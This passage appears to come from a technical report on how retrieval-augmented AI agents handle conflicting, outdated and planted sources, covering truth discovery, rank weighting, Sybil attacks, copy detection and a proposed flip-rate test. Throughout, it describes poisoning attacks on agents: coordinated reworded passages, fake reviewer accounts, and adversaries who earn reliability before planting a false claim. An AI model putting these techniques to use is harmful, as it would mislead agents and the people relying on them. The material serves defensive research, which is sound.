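Language models that read all their sources together can also miss the right answer when other sources are outdated. *HoH* (2025), a test with 96,124 questions, reports that outdated pages reduced mainstream models' accuracy by at least 20%, even when the models had the current information. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models with search tools on questions about medical guidelines. With one tool, GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7% to 85.3%, but GPT-4.1's fell from 78.1% to 76.9%. The researchers mainly blame conflicts between the right guideline and other documents that the search returned.

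The repetition bias that Schuster and colleagues found could also hurt the recall. When two identical tables from social media users contradicted one from a government agency, all 13 models favoured the social media version, even if both tables came from the same user. When the researchers put two users' names on a single table, the models still favoured the agency's version. Repeated text mattered more than the number of people behind it. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference for the agency.

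*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can keep a poorly supported right answer while rejecting a false one. Its data set, RAMDocs, has 500 questions with one to three right answers each. For example, someone who asks when Michael Jordan was born could mean the basketball player (1963) or the professor (1956). One to three documents support each right answer. Up to two more documents contain a false answer that the researchers swapped in, and up to two others are irrelevant or of poor quality. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one.

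The researchers also built a system called MADAM-RAG, which gives each document to a separate copy of the model. Another copy summarises the answers and explains its reasoning. The first copies then read this summary and can revise their answers, for up to three rounds. These are the shares of correct responses on RAMDocs:

| Model | All documents read together | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 34.4% |
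| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The gains are small, and all three models date from 2024, so current models may score higher with either method.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of documents given to Llama. When one right answer had a single document and the other had up to three, accuracy fell by up to 8% if the model read everything together, and by less with MADAM-RAG. In another test, two right answers had one document each, and the researchers added one to three documents with a false answer. Accuracy fell by 46% when the model read everything together. It also fell with MADAM-RAG but stayed higher. A system that keeps every answer supported by even one document would do well on the first test but badly on the second, where it would also keep the false answer.

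RAMDocs is easier than the recall in one respect, because the system can list both Michael Jordans' birth years as correct, while a blender can't be both safe and under recall for a fire risk. MADAM-RAG loses the protection of reading sources separately, because the summary can carry a planted claim to every copy of the model.

### Estimating reliability from past answers

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes truth discovery methods, which combine conflicting information by estimating how reliable each source is. The software uses these estimates to decide which claims are true, but the estimates themselves depend on which claims are true. It therefore starts with a guess and alternates between scoring the sources and evaluating the claims.

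Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, apply this to RAG in a system called RA-RAG. All N sources start with a weight of 1, and a weighted vote picks an answer to each of a set of test questions. The software then scores each source and turns the score into a new weight:

w = the source's answers that match the winning answers / questions the source answered

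v = N × w − 1

It repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle. Suppose five sources answer four routine questions about kitchen appliances, and three of them also say whether the blender is safe:

| Source | Matches on routine questions | Blender | Weight, round 1 | Score after round 1 | Weight, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | Recalled | 1 | 4/5 | 3 |
| B | 1 of 4 | Safe | 1 | 2/5 | 1 |
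| C | 1 of 4 | Safe | 1 | 2/5 | 1 |
| D | 4 of 4 | No answer | 1 | 4/4 | 4 |
| E | 4 of 4 | No answer | 1 | 4/4 | 4 |

In round 1, "safe" wins 2 to 1, so A loses credit for its answer about the blender and B and C gain some. A still has a much better record on the other questions, so "recalled" wins 3 to 2 in round 2. The software then raises A's weight to 4 and lowers B's and C's to 0, and the verdict no longer changes.

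Hwang and colleagues give an example from their tests in which a lone source was right. Asked when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return, two sources answered November 2018, one answered November 2017, and three had no answer. The two sources that answered 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and the one that answered 2017 had 0.89. RA-RAG chose 2017, which was correct, while a vote that counted every source equally chose 2018.

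In another test, the researchers used nine sources. Some gave the right answer 90% of the time, and the others, the adversaries, only 10%. Giving every source an equal vote worked much worse once there were more than four adversaries, while RA-RAG held up well. RA-RAG's result may depend on the adversaries giving different false answers. If most of the sources gave the same false answers, they would win the first round and receive the highest scores.

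Outvoting nine old pages is much harder than outvoting two. With ten sources, a perfect record gives the recall notice a weight of 9. The nine old pages have a combined weight of 9 × (10w − 1), where w is their average score, so the notice wins only if w is below 20%. In its tests, RA-RAG used only the four most reliable sources that addressed a question. There would then be three old pages, and the notice would still lose unless their average score was below 40%.

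Old product pages are usually more accurate than that. They may have been right about the blender when they were written, and their accuracy on other questions doesn't reveal whether this answer is out of date. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a source's reliability can also differ from one subject to another.

The scores can be accurate for sources that make many checkable claims. For two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news, Hwang and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%. Fact-checks gave 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8%. But the researchers warn that someone could hack a reliable account and use it to spread false information before its score drops. A patient adversary could do the same without hacking, by publishing accurate specifications for a year to earn a high weight and then posting one false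 recall.

### Search rank as a weight

An agent can also use search rank as a sign of reliability. ReliabilityRAG, the filter by Shen and colleagues, keeps the largest set of documents whose separate answers don't contradict each other, and it uses rank in two ways.

In the version for lists of up to about 20 documents, the filter uses rank only to break ties. If one honest page announces a recall and nine honest pages predate it, the filter discards the recall page even when it ranks first, because the nine older pages form a larger set. The researchers prove that the filter keeps exactly the honest documents if the contradiction checker is perfect and fewer than half the documents are planted. But the proof also assumes that honest documents never contradict each other, and here the recall page contradicts the older ones.

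In the version for longer lists, the model answers from random samples that favor higher-ranked documents, and the contradiction filter then compares the answers. In the main tests, the software drew 20 pairs from 50 documents and gave each document 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, so the top document had about 10% of the total weight and the last about 0.06%.

If planted documents have a share η of the weight, a sample of m documents contains none of them with probability (1 − η)^m. For η = 0.1 and m = 2, that is 81%. The chance that fewer than half of the 20 samples are clean is then at most

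exp(−2 × 20 × (0.81 − 0.5)²) ≈ 2%

The method is therefore safe about 98% of the time if its combining rule works whenever at least half the samples are clean. If η is above about 29%, fewer than half the samples are clean on average, and this guarantee no longer holds.

Shen and colleagues compared this version with RobustRAG, which gives each source an equal vote on keywords. These are the results for GPT-4o mini on trivia questions, with one document making a false claim among 50:

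| Rank of the planted document | Accuracy, RobustRAG | Accuracy, weighted by rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.6% | 59.6% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 75.4% |
| 50 | 63.0% | 74.6% |

RobustRAG's accuracy hardly depended on where the planted document ranked. The weighted method was about 12 points more accurate than RobustRAG when the planted document ranked low, but slightly less accurate when it ranked first. Some of the 12 points probably come from letting the model read whole documents instead of keywords, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

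The researchers argue that the top position is hard to reach because search engines have fought manipulation for over two decades. But before these tests, the researchers re-sorted Google's results with a program that scores relevance to the question. An adversary can raise that score by writing a page that answers the question directly, or avoid having to get a new page ranked by commenting in a thread that already ranks well.

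### Answers more popular than people expect

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a method for questions on which most people are wrong and a better-informed minority is right. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous. Many of those who knew the capital is Harrisburg still expected others to say yes. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were. People who know these figures but are unsure whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict something between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, so "no", the right answer,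 is more popular than predicted.

The method requires many people to answer honestly. Each answer must be more common when it is true than when it is false, and people must know roughly how common it would be in each case. Prelec and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the method picks the answer that the available evidence best supports. Across 490 questions, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people's predictions were often close to an even split.

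Web pages don't come with predictions about what other pages say, so an agent would have to estimate them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) estimates them for a group of language models from how each model's answers relate to the others'. It finds less room for improvement among models than among people.

This method is also very easy to attack when there are few sources, because honest people don't expect the planted claim and so predict little support for it. Suppose nine honest owners say the blender is safe, and each predicts that 5% of owners will report a recall. A rival falsely reports a recall and predicts that nobody else will report one. The average prediction is now 4.5%, but the actual share is 10%, so the false recall is surprisingly popular and wins. It would lose only if the honest owners' predictions averaged more than 11.1%.

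Prelec and colleagues warn that someone could submit a dishonestly low prediction, and suggest a scoring system that rewards honest answers. The reward may not deter a rival who would gain more from hurting the blender's sales. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original method assumes people don't answer strategically. An article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences calls subverting the method conceivable but very hard. That may be true of a large survey, where one vote changes little, but one vote among ten reviews is enough to change the result.

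### Signals an adversary can fake

An agent that favours recent sources would side with the recall, which is newer than the nine pages that contradict it. But anyone can put today's date on a page, so under this rule whoever publishes last decides the verdict. Dates are more useful when they come from a record that the adversary can't edit. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on questions about laws that had changed. Restricting the search to the versions in force on the relevant date made answers more accurate, and accuracy dropped substantially when this filter was removed.

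An official tone is very easy to imitate, since a language model can write a convincing recall notice with a reference number and a hotline. A domain's reputation is harder to exploit, except on sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where anyone can post.

Asking a model to rate how trustworthy its sources are may add little. In a small trial, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model rate its retrieved documents before rewriting its answers, and its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring separately whether a model changes its belief more for reliable sources and whether it changes its belief more for claims that bring it closer to the truth. A model with only the first ability would still accept a false recall notice from a hacked agency account.

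### Signed origin and the right to make a claim

A digital signature is much harder to fake than a date or a tone. *AI Identity* (2026) describes C2PA, an industry standard that attaches a signed record to a file. The record shows which AI model produced or changed the file, what went into it and how it was edited. If the recall notice carried a signature that the agent could match to the safety agency, a rival couldn't forge it without the agency's key. But a signature doesn't show that a statement is true, and the rival can sign its own false review.

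Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, had agents choose between two software packages. One package's description falsely claimed that development of the other had stopped. In the paper's example, the other package had 69 times as many weekly downloads and a more recent release. An undefended agent chose the package with the false claim in all 72 trials. When the publisher's valid signature was added, it still did so in 69 of 72, and in half of its replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Labelling each description as its publisher's own words made no difference.

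Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher has the right to make a claim about a particular subject. A publisher can describe its own package, for example, but can't announce that a competitor's has been discontinued. Software can check this against the registry's record of who owns each package, without knowing whether the claim is true. When the researchers used the check to decide which descriptions needed intervention, it stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. On 13 other agents, deleting sentences that failed the check reduced the attack's success rate from 50.7% to 10.3%.

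The check can't catch a publisher's lies about its own product. It also works poorly for product reviews, because an honest reviewer of a blender doesn't own the company that makes it. A shop could require reviewers to have bought the blender, but a rival could buy one and still post a false review.

Checking a source's standing works much better for the recall, because only the maker or a safety agency has the authority to announce one. The agent can search the agency's website for the blender's model number. It should find the site's address itself, because a planted page could link to a copy. Whether the recall is listed there will show if it is real, which the vote can't show because the count is the same either way.

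### Choosing between equal votes and weights

Equal votes limit the damage when the agent doesn't know which source an adversary controls. If the weights of k sources add up to 1, the largest weight is at least 1/k, and it equals 1/k only when all the weights are equal. With ten equal sources, an adversary who plants one item controls 10% of the vote. For the recall notice to outvote nine pages by weight alone, it would need more than half of the total weight, and anyone who took over the agency's account could then outvote them with a false recall.

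Weighting sources helps most when the adversary can reach only some of them. If a planted forum comment has 1% of the weight, the honest sources are safe with any lead above 1%, whereas with ten equally weighted sources they need a lead above 10%. This protection fails if the adversary can move to a source with more weight, so the weights should reflect how hard each source is to take over as well as how accurate it has been. If the nine old pages all copied one press release, equal voting counts a single source nine times.

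An agent rarely has good grounds to trust one owner's review more than another's, so giving each review an equal vote is a sensible default. Questions about recalls, laws and medical guidelines often have an official record. An agent can check that record first and let a confirmed entry override the vote, without giving the record's publisher extra weight on anything else.

The review of the smoking motor is harder to check, because no public record lists what happened in one person's kitchen. Finding no recall on an agency's site doesn't disprove the review, since a fault exists before anyone recalls the product. The agent could keep its recommendation and add that one owner reports smoke, that it couldn't confirm this, and that it found no recall. A rival could still get a sentence into the answer this way, but readers would also see a warning from an honest owner who was the first to notice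 a dangerous fault.

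## When one author poses as many

When ten reviews get equal votes, an adversary is limited to a tenth of the result only if they wrote just one of the reviews. RobustRAG's certificates have the same gap, because they don't limit how many items one person can write.

Suppose nine honest owners of another blender vote 6 to 3 in favour of buying it. A rival posts four negative reviews under four names, and the vote becomes 6 to 7 against. If the shop knew that all four had the same author and counted them as one vote, the result would be 6 to 4 in favour.

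Posing as several independent parties is called a Sybil attack. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, measured how it affects defences that answer from each source separately. They planted three passages per question, all supporting the same false answer, and had a small model (Qwen2.5-7B) read five passages. Their short-answer versions of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG gave identical results:

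| Planted passages among the five | False answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8% |
| 2 | 51.9% |
| 3 | 59.1% |

The model gave the false answer to 13.8% of the questions when it had no documents, so one planted passage probably added less than ten points. Two planted passages had a much larger effect, although they were still a minority. The other three passages often disagreed with each other or didn't answer the question, so the two planted ones were the largest group that agreed. The questions with more planted passages may also have been harder, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of planted passages.

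### Why strangers are hard to count

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers a computer network whose participants know each other only through messages. Each participant has to decide which identities to accept as separate participants. A trusted authority could certify the identities. Without one, a participant can test each identity directly or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for new ones.

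A direct test requires each participant to do something that one participant couldn't do twice at once, such as solving a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing. An attacker with five times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as five participants. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of participants by solving one puzzle and then using the same computer for the next.

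Vouching has a similar weakness. If a new identity needs q accepted identities to vouch for it, an attacker who already has q can approve as many more as it likes. And if honest participants don't all run their tests at the same time, an attacker with one ordinary computer can introduce itself under a different name to each group of q honest participants. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, it gets 100 identities.

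Douceur concludes that large systems can't realistically meet these conditions. Review sites don't meet them, because people open accounts at different times and with very different resources.

### Verified and costly identities

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. The certifying authority must ensure that each person gets exactly one identity, and Douceur's proof does not include a method for this. A government document or a bank account can serve as evidence, but some people have access to other people's documents and accounts.

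Charging for each identity is less strict. An attacker can reuse a computer after solving a puzzle but can't reuse money spent on a fee. If each account costs f, an attacker with a budget of B can open at most B / f accounts. A shop that accepts reviews only from buyers charges such a fee. At $100 per blender, the rival's four reviews would cost $400, or less if it can return the blenders. That would deter a prankster, but probably not a company that expects to gain thousands of dollars in sales.

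In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) point out that fees and requests for personal documents also drive away honest users. This can partly offset the protection, because if half of the honest reviewers leave, their margin is likely to shrink by about half, and the rival needs fewer fake accounts to overcome it. Tests that only a human can pass burden users less, but an attacker can display the tests on its own website and have visitors solve them.

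### Limits drawn from trust networks

Yu and colleagues' SybilGuard uses relationships between people instead of documents or fees. It treats identities as points in a network and links people who know and trust each other. An attacker can create a million accounts and link them to one another, but it has to deceive a real person to get each link to the honest part of the network, called an attack edge.

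Each identity sends out a route of w steps through the network, and one identity accepts another if their routes cross. Each identity also has a fixed rule that pairs each incoming link with an outgoing one, so two routes that arrive by the same link also leave by the same link. Routes from the fake accounts that cross the same attack edge therefore merge. With g attack edges, the fake accounts that an honest user accepts fall into at most g groups, each with at most w members. This holds with high probability if the honest part of the network is well connected and g is small.

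In a network of a million people, w is about 2,000. An attacker with ten attack edges could then get 20,000 fake accounts admitted, which is only 2% of the network but far more than the number of reviewers for a typical blender. The limit on groups is more useful here, because if the shop gives each group one vote, the attacker gets at most ten. Some honest people would have to share a vote, because SybilGuard can also put strangers in the same group.

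Tran, Min and colleagues (2009), in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, designed a system called SumUp specifically for votes. A trusted vote collector sits at one point in the network, and each vote needs a path of links from the voter to the collector. Links near the collector can carry many votes, but links further away can carry only one each. A thousand fake accounts behind one distant attack edge therefore get one vote between them. If n is the number of people in the network and V is the most votes the system will collect on an item, then

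expected fake votes per attack edge = 1 + O((V / n) × log V)

The O term means that the excess over 1 is at most a constant times the expression in brackets. This excess is close to zero when only a small share of the network votes. SybilLimit, a successor to SybilGuard, would let through 10 to 30 fake votes per attack edge in a network of a million people.

Tran and colleagues tested SumUp with 100 attack edges in several networks, including real ones from YouTube and Flickr. On average it counted no more than 100 fake votes, and it kept over 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of users voted. The proof assumes that attack edges are few and randomly placed in a well-connected network. An attacker right beside the collector could cast many more votes, so SumUp also lets the collector mark votes as fake, which gradually reduces the capacity of the links that carried them.

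The limit applies to each link, not each person, so a rival who wins the trust of four honest users gets about four votes, enough to turn the 6–3 vote into 6–7. That wouldn't be hard on a site where people accept friend requests from strangers.

### Influence that a rater has to earn

An account can also start with almost no influence and gain more by being useful. Resnick and Sami proposed an algorithm for this, the influence limiter, in 2007. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) summarises how it works and what they proved about it.

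The algorithm works in a system that uses other people's ratings to predict how much a user will like each product. When someone rates a product, the software records how far the rating moved the prediction. If the user later rates the same product, the software can tell whether that movement made the prediction better or worse, and it updates the rater's balance. The rater's influence on the next product is limited so that

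greatest possible harm ≤ balance so far + D / n

Here D is the total damage the designer will tolerate, and n is the number of fake accounts the system should withstand. Each account can do at most D / n of damage overall, so n accounts can do at most D. With D = 1 and n = 100, each newcomer starts with an allowance of 0.01. The proof doesn't require any particular share of the raters to be honest, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts could do ten times the tolerated damage.

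However, the system also ignores much of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami prove that it discards at most O(log(n / D)) of the information from each honest rater. They also prove that any system with the same protection must lose about this much in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell an informed newcomer from a random guesser. Raising n from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the logarithm when D = 1, so the bound grows slowly as the system guards against more accounts, but a system that could withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to ignore everyone.

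The guarantee covers net damage across all products, so a rival could still build up credit with accurate ratings and use it all on one blender. Users as a group would have gained about as much as they lost, but the people choosing that blender would bear the loss. The proof also covers only the immediate change in a prediction, not the harm from a rating that distorts later predictions.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a later system that also limits the damage each malicious user can do, but someone still has to limit how many users one person can pretend to be.

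### When honest sources copy each other

Separate authors can also amount to one source, without trying to deceive anybody, when they repeat the same error. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives two examples of errors that spread across many sources, the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

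*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) detects copying by looking for shared errors. Two websites that give a blender's correct wattage may have checked it separately. If both give the same wrong wattage, one probably copied the other, since there are many wrong numbers they could have given.

Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 possible wrong values, and a copier copies 80% of its values. These settings, which the researchers used on real data, give the following probabilities for any one fact:

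| | Independent sources | One copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the right value | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| Both give the same wrong value | 0.04% | 16% | 400 |

A single shared error is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than a long list of shared right answers. As in truth discovery, the software alternates between two estimates, in this case who copies whom and what is true. A source that certainly copies another then gets only 0.2 of a vote, which is above zero because the source supplies some values itself.

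In the paper's small example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copy a third, which is often wrong, so a simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Discounting the copies corrects two of those errors, and giving more weight to accurate sources corrects the last. On lists of book authors from 877 online bookstores, a simple majority vote was right for 71 of the 100 books checked, and the paper's full method was right for 89.

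Shared errors can reveal a common author when each source contains many factual claims that also appear in others. A typical blender review contains a few claims about one product, so two reviews rarely share enough errors for this method to work.

### The effective number of sources

Statisticians can express ordinary dependence as a smaller number of independent sources. Suppose n sources each estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. The average of the estimates then has variance

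s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent sources would have variance s² / m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten sources with a correlation, r, of 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent sources. Adding more hardly helps, because they can never count as more than 1 / r independent sources, which is 2 here. If r is 0.1, the ten sources count as about 5.3. If all ten copied one press release without changes, r is 1 and they count as one.

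Correcting for the correlation r between sources is a good way to avoid overconfidence when honest sources rely on each other, but it does not guarantee protection against an adversary. The agent has to estimate r from past answers. A rival could run four accounts that disagree about toasters and kettles as much as strangers do, then have all four attack the same blender, so the estimated correlation would be close to zero just before the attack. The formula also applies to random errors, while the rival chooses its error. Four planted one-star ratings lower an average by the same amount whatever value of r the agent uses.

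Copy detection has the same problem. Dong and colleagues simulated a set of 25 sources, then added others that deliberately gave a false value. Even 1,000 exact copiers of one bad source couldn't change a single accepted value, but six copiers could when each copied only half of its values and picked the rest at random. Four were enough when the original source was accurate about everything else and each copier copied 80% of its values. Changing five values at once took more than 700 of these accurate-looking copiers, but the blender seller needs to change only one.

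### From items to parties

If each party can supply at most c of the items, an agent can turn a certificate that covers planted items into one that covers parties. Because p parties can supply at most p × c items, a result that is safe against k' planted items is safe against k' / c parties, rounded down.

In the honest 6–3 vote, two added votes can't change the result, but three can force a tie. The vote is therefore safe against two parties that can each post one review, or one party that can post two. The result is no longer guaranteed if a party can post three or more, and the rival in the example posted four.

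Douceur gives the same rule in terms of shares. If each bad participant can present g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of bad identities tolerates only a share φ / g of bad participants. A median tolerates almost half of its values being bad, so if each bad participant can supply five values, it tolerates just under 10% of participants being bad.

The agent doesn't have to know which sources are dishonest. Yu and colleagues note that if at most g groups contain fake identities, choosing one member from each of 2g + 1 groups guarantees an honest majority. The honest sources still have to agree with each other for the vote to produce the right answer.

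The limit c must hold for the adversary, not just for a typical author. A shop may find that 99% of its customers write one review per product, but that doesn't limit how many the other 1% can write.

### What an agent can do on the open web

Most of these remedies need information that a web-searching agent doesn't have. A shop has records of who paid for a blender, and a social network has records of who trusts whom, but the agent usually sees only a username and some text. It also rarely learns whether its user liked the product, so it can't keep the balances that the influence limiter needs. The platforms could apply the remedies themselves and publish the results, such as a count of verified buyers, but the agent would then have to trust the platforms' checks.

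An agent can set a limit on its own by accepting only one item per website. This is crude, because it counts thousands of Reddit users as one source and someone with five websites as five. In the Fudan study, $14 bought 13 posts on five platforms, so a limit of one item per platform would still have let five through.

Recent work on RAG has paid little attention to where documents come from. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found only four papers that mainly concern protecting the document collection or tracing bad answers back to it. One of them, *Proof-Carrying Answers*, attaches a cryptographic record of origin to the evidence behind an answer. Such a record could help an agent group documents by publisher, though a party that publishes under several names would still be counted as several publishers.

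An agent could instead look for signs of common authorship in the text. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, had a language model write groups of six passages that support the same false answer. A filter that compares the words in each pair of passages caught every group of near-identical copies but none of the reworded groups. A filter based on embeddings, which compares meaning, did better, but it also flagged honest passages on the same topic:

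| Similarity needed to flag a pair | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Even a 1.8% error rate is high for an agent that compares every pair of reviews. Ten honest reviews make 45 pairs, so if the errors were independent, the filter would wrongly flag at least one pair about 56% of the time.

Rewording also made the attack more persuasive. Lee and Kim gave the model Qwen2.5-72B six planted passages along with two that supported the right answer and two others. The model gave the false answer to 22.8% of questions when the planted passages were reworded and to only 4.0% when they were near-identical. But it gave the right answer to just 19.2% of questions with reworded passages and 16.4% with near-identical ones, where it mostly declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer. Near-identical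 copies might therefore be enough for a rival who only wants to stop an agent from recommending a blender.

Li and colleagues built CoordGuard, a filter that removes whole groups of passages that are unusually close to each other and to the question. Removing every such group cut the attack's success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%, but it also cut accuracy without an attack from 32.8% to 19.2%. A more cautious version that removed only groups with unusually high scores kept accuracy at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks succeed.

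The researchers acknowledge that honest passages about the same fact can look just like passages from a coordinated group. If eight owners praise a blender's motor in similar words and one rival says it smokes, the filter might remove the owners' reviews and keep the rival's, which could be worse than having no filter.

An agent that can't determine who wrote the reviews can still tell the user how much the verdict depends on their independence. If six reviews are favourable and three are not, it could say that the verdict holds unless one party wrote at least three of the favourable ones.

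## Measuring the movement and stating a guarantee

When an agent combines ten separate votes by a fixed rule, anyone can calculate how far one planted review could move the result. Most agents instead have a model read all the sources together, so a developer has to measure the effect. Published attack success rates are a poor substitute for that measurement because they count different things (citations, mentions, wrong answers), and some include answers that would have been the same without the attack.

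The test described here is a proposal. Researchers have used most of its parts separately, but nobody seems to have published results from all of them together.

### Three versions of each question

Suppose an agent reads ten reviews per product. For each product, the developer saves ten honest reviews and runs the agent on three versions of the list:

| Version | What the agent reads | What can change the verdict |
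|---|---|---|
| Honest | Ten honest reviews | Ordinary variation between runs |
| Filler | Nine honest reviews and a neutral one | Variation, and the loss of an honest review |
| Planted | Nine honest reviews and the planted one | Variation, the loss of an honest review, and the planted text |

The filler review has the same length and position as the planted one but contains only details that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a description of the box. Without it, the developer couldn't tell whether a verdict changed because of the rival's claim or because the list lost an honest review.

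*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) avoids this loss by lengthening the list from five passages to six during an attack, so the planted passage replaces none of the original five. This setup fits a shop's agent that reads every review, but a web-searching agent usually keeps a fixed number of pages, so a planted page pushes out an honest one.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) shows why the honest version matters. Dahal and Xiong planted one passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions, and 60 of Llama-3-8B's answers then contained the attacker's false answer, an attack success rate of 60%. But 17 answers had contained it before the attack, and only 46 changed from not containing it to containing it. Removing the planted passage made the false answer disappear from 45 of those 46.

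An agent can also change its answer when its sources stay the same, so the developer needs to run each version several times. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which a company's working RAG system answered 739 questions ten times each, and traces every difference between runs to the step where it began. In the test proposed here, saving the list of sources removes differences that begin in the search. The test then measures only P(moved | exposure), so the developer needs separate runs with live searches to estimate exposure.

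Making the model always choose its most probable next token won't remove all the variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) cites work in which models using this setting still produced different code for the same request. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the setting just to reduce variation, because that also changes the behaviour under test.

### Flip rate and score shift

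The developer runs the honest version 20 times and the other two versions ten times each. The most common verdict in the first ten honest runs becomes the reference verdict. Let h, f and a be the shares of the other honest runs, the filler runs and the planted runs that give a different verdict, averaged over all the products. Then

flip rate = a − h

effect of losing an honest review = f − h

effect of the planted text = a − f

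Suppose the verdict differs from the reference in 4% of honest runs, 7% of filler runs and 19% of planted runs. The flip rate is then 15 percentage points, of which 3 come from losing an honest review and 12 from the rival's text.

A flip rate of 15% could mean that the planted review changes each product's verdict in 15% of runs, or that it changes the verdict on 15% of products every time. The second case gives a rival a reliable attack if its target is one of those products. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes the intraclass correlation, which would distinguish the two cases. It is the share of total variation that comes from differences between questions (here, products) rather than between runs.

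For agents that give scores, the developer can report

score shift = average score in planted runs − average score in honest runs

If the blender averages 4.0 stars without the planted review and 3.7 with it, the shift is −0.3. The developer should report the largest shifts as well as the average shift, since a half-star drop on one product in ten changes the average by only 0.05 stars.

Another useful measure is the number of honest items the agent needs to keep the flip rate at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. For a plain average, this number can be calculated directly. If n honest ratings average 4.0, a planted one-star rating lowers the average by 3 / (n + 1), so the average stays at or above a cut-off of 3.8 when n is at least 14. No such formula exists for a language model, so the developer has to test several list lengths and find the shortest length at which the flip rate is low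 and stays low for longer lists. Only honest items that address the planted claim should count.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a changed verdict. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of TrustRAG, a defence that filters out suspicious passages and then has the model resolve the remaining conflicts. When they searched the responses for the attacker's false answer, the defence seemed useless, because it removed the false answer from 20 responses and added it to 20 others. They then read all 40 pairs of responses and confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the additions. In the other 14 additions, the model mentioned the false answer but questioned or rejected it.

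They also used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each response endorsed the false answer. It counted 35 endorsements without the defence and 11 with it. In a separate check on 95 responses, the judge model gave a firm yes or no on 69, and 64 of those verdicts matched the human readers'. It marked the other 26 as uncertain, so developers who use a judge model should report uncertain cases separately. Scoring is much easier when the agent must end with "buy" or "don't buy".

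### What to vary and what to report beside it

A single flip rate describes one arrangement of the sources, so the developer should vary the planted item's position, its length and the number of honest items. Three positions, three lengths and four numbers of honest items make 36 combinations. With 300 products and ten runs each of the filler and planted versions, that takes 216,000 runs. Changing one factor at a time takes eight settings and 48,000 runs, but it could miss a long review that changes the agent's conclusion only at the top of the list. The developer could also use fewer runs by giving each product a random combination and estimating each factor's effect from the whole set.

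Results for one planted item may not hold for several. Dahal and Xiong tested two filters that flag unusual patterns in the search scores of retrieved passages. On HotpotQA, each filter caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage per question, but none of 96 with five.

A low flip rate is easy to achieve. An agent that recommends every blender has a flip rate of zero, and so does one that ignores any claim found in only one source. The developer should therefore report two other figures beside it:

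- clean accuracy, the share of questions with known answers that the agent gets right from honest items alone
- lone-source retention, the share of questions on which the agent keeps a correct claim that appears in only one source, such as a real recall notice among nine older pages

The true and false lone claims should look alike. If all the real recall notices were formal and all the planted reviews chatty, an agent could do well by judging tone.

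The developer should run the same test with and without any defence. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be careful about unreliable evidence, the share of answers endorsing the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. A developer who tested only the protected agent wouldn't have known that the instruction made it worse. TrustRAG did much better on this measure, but it may have made ordinary answers vaguer. With no attack, the judge couldn't tell whether TrustRAG's answer was right for 147 of 200 HotpotQA questions.

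### What 300 trials can show

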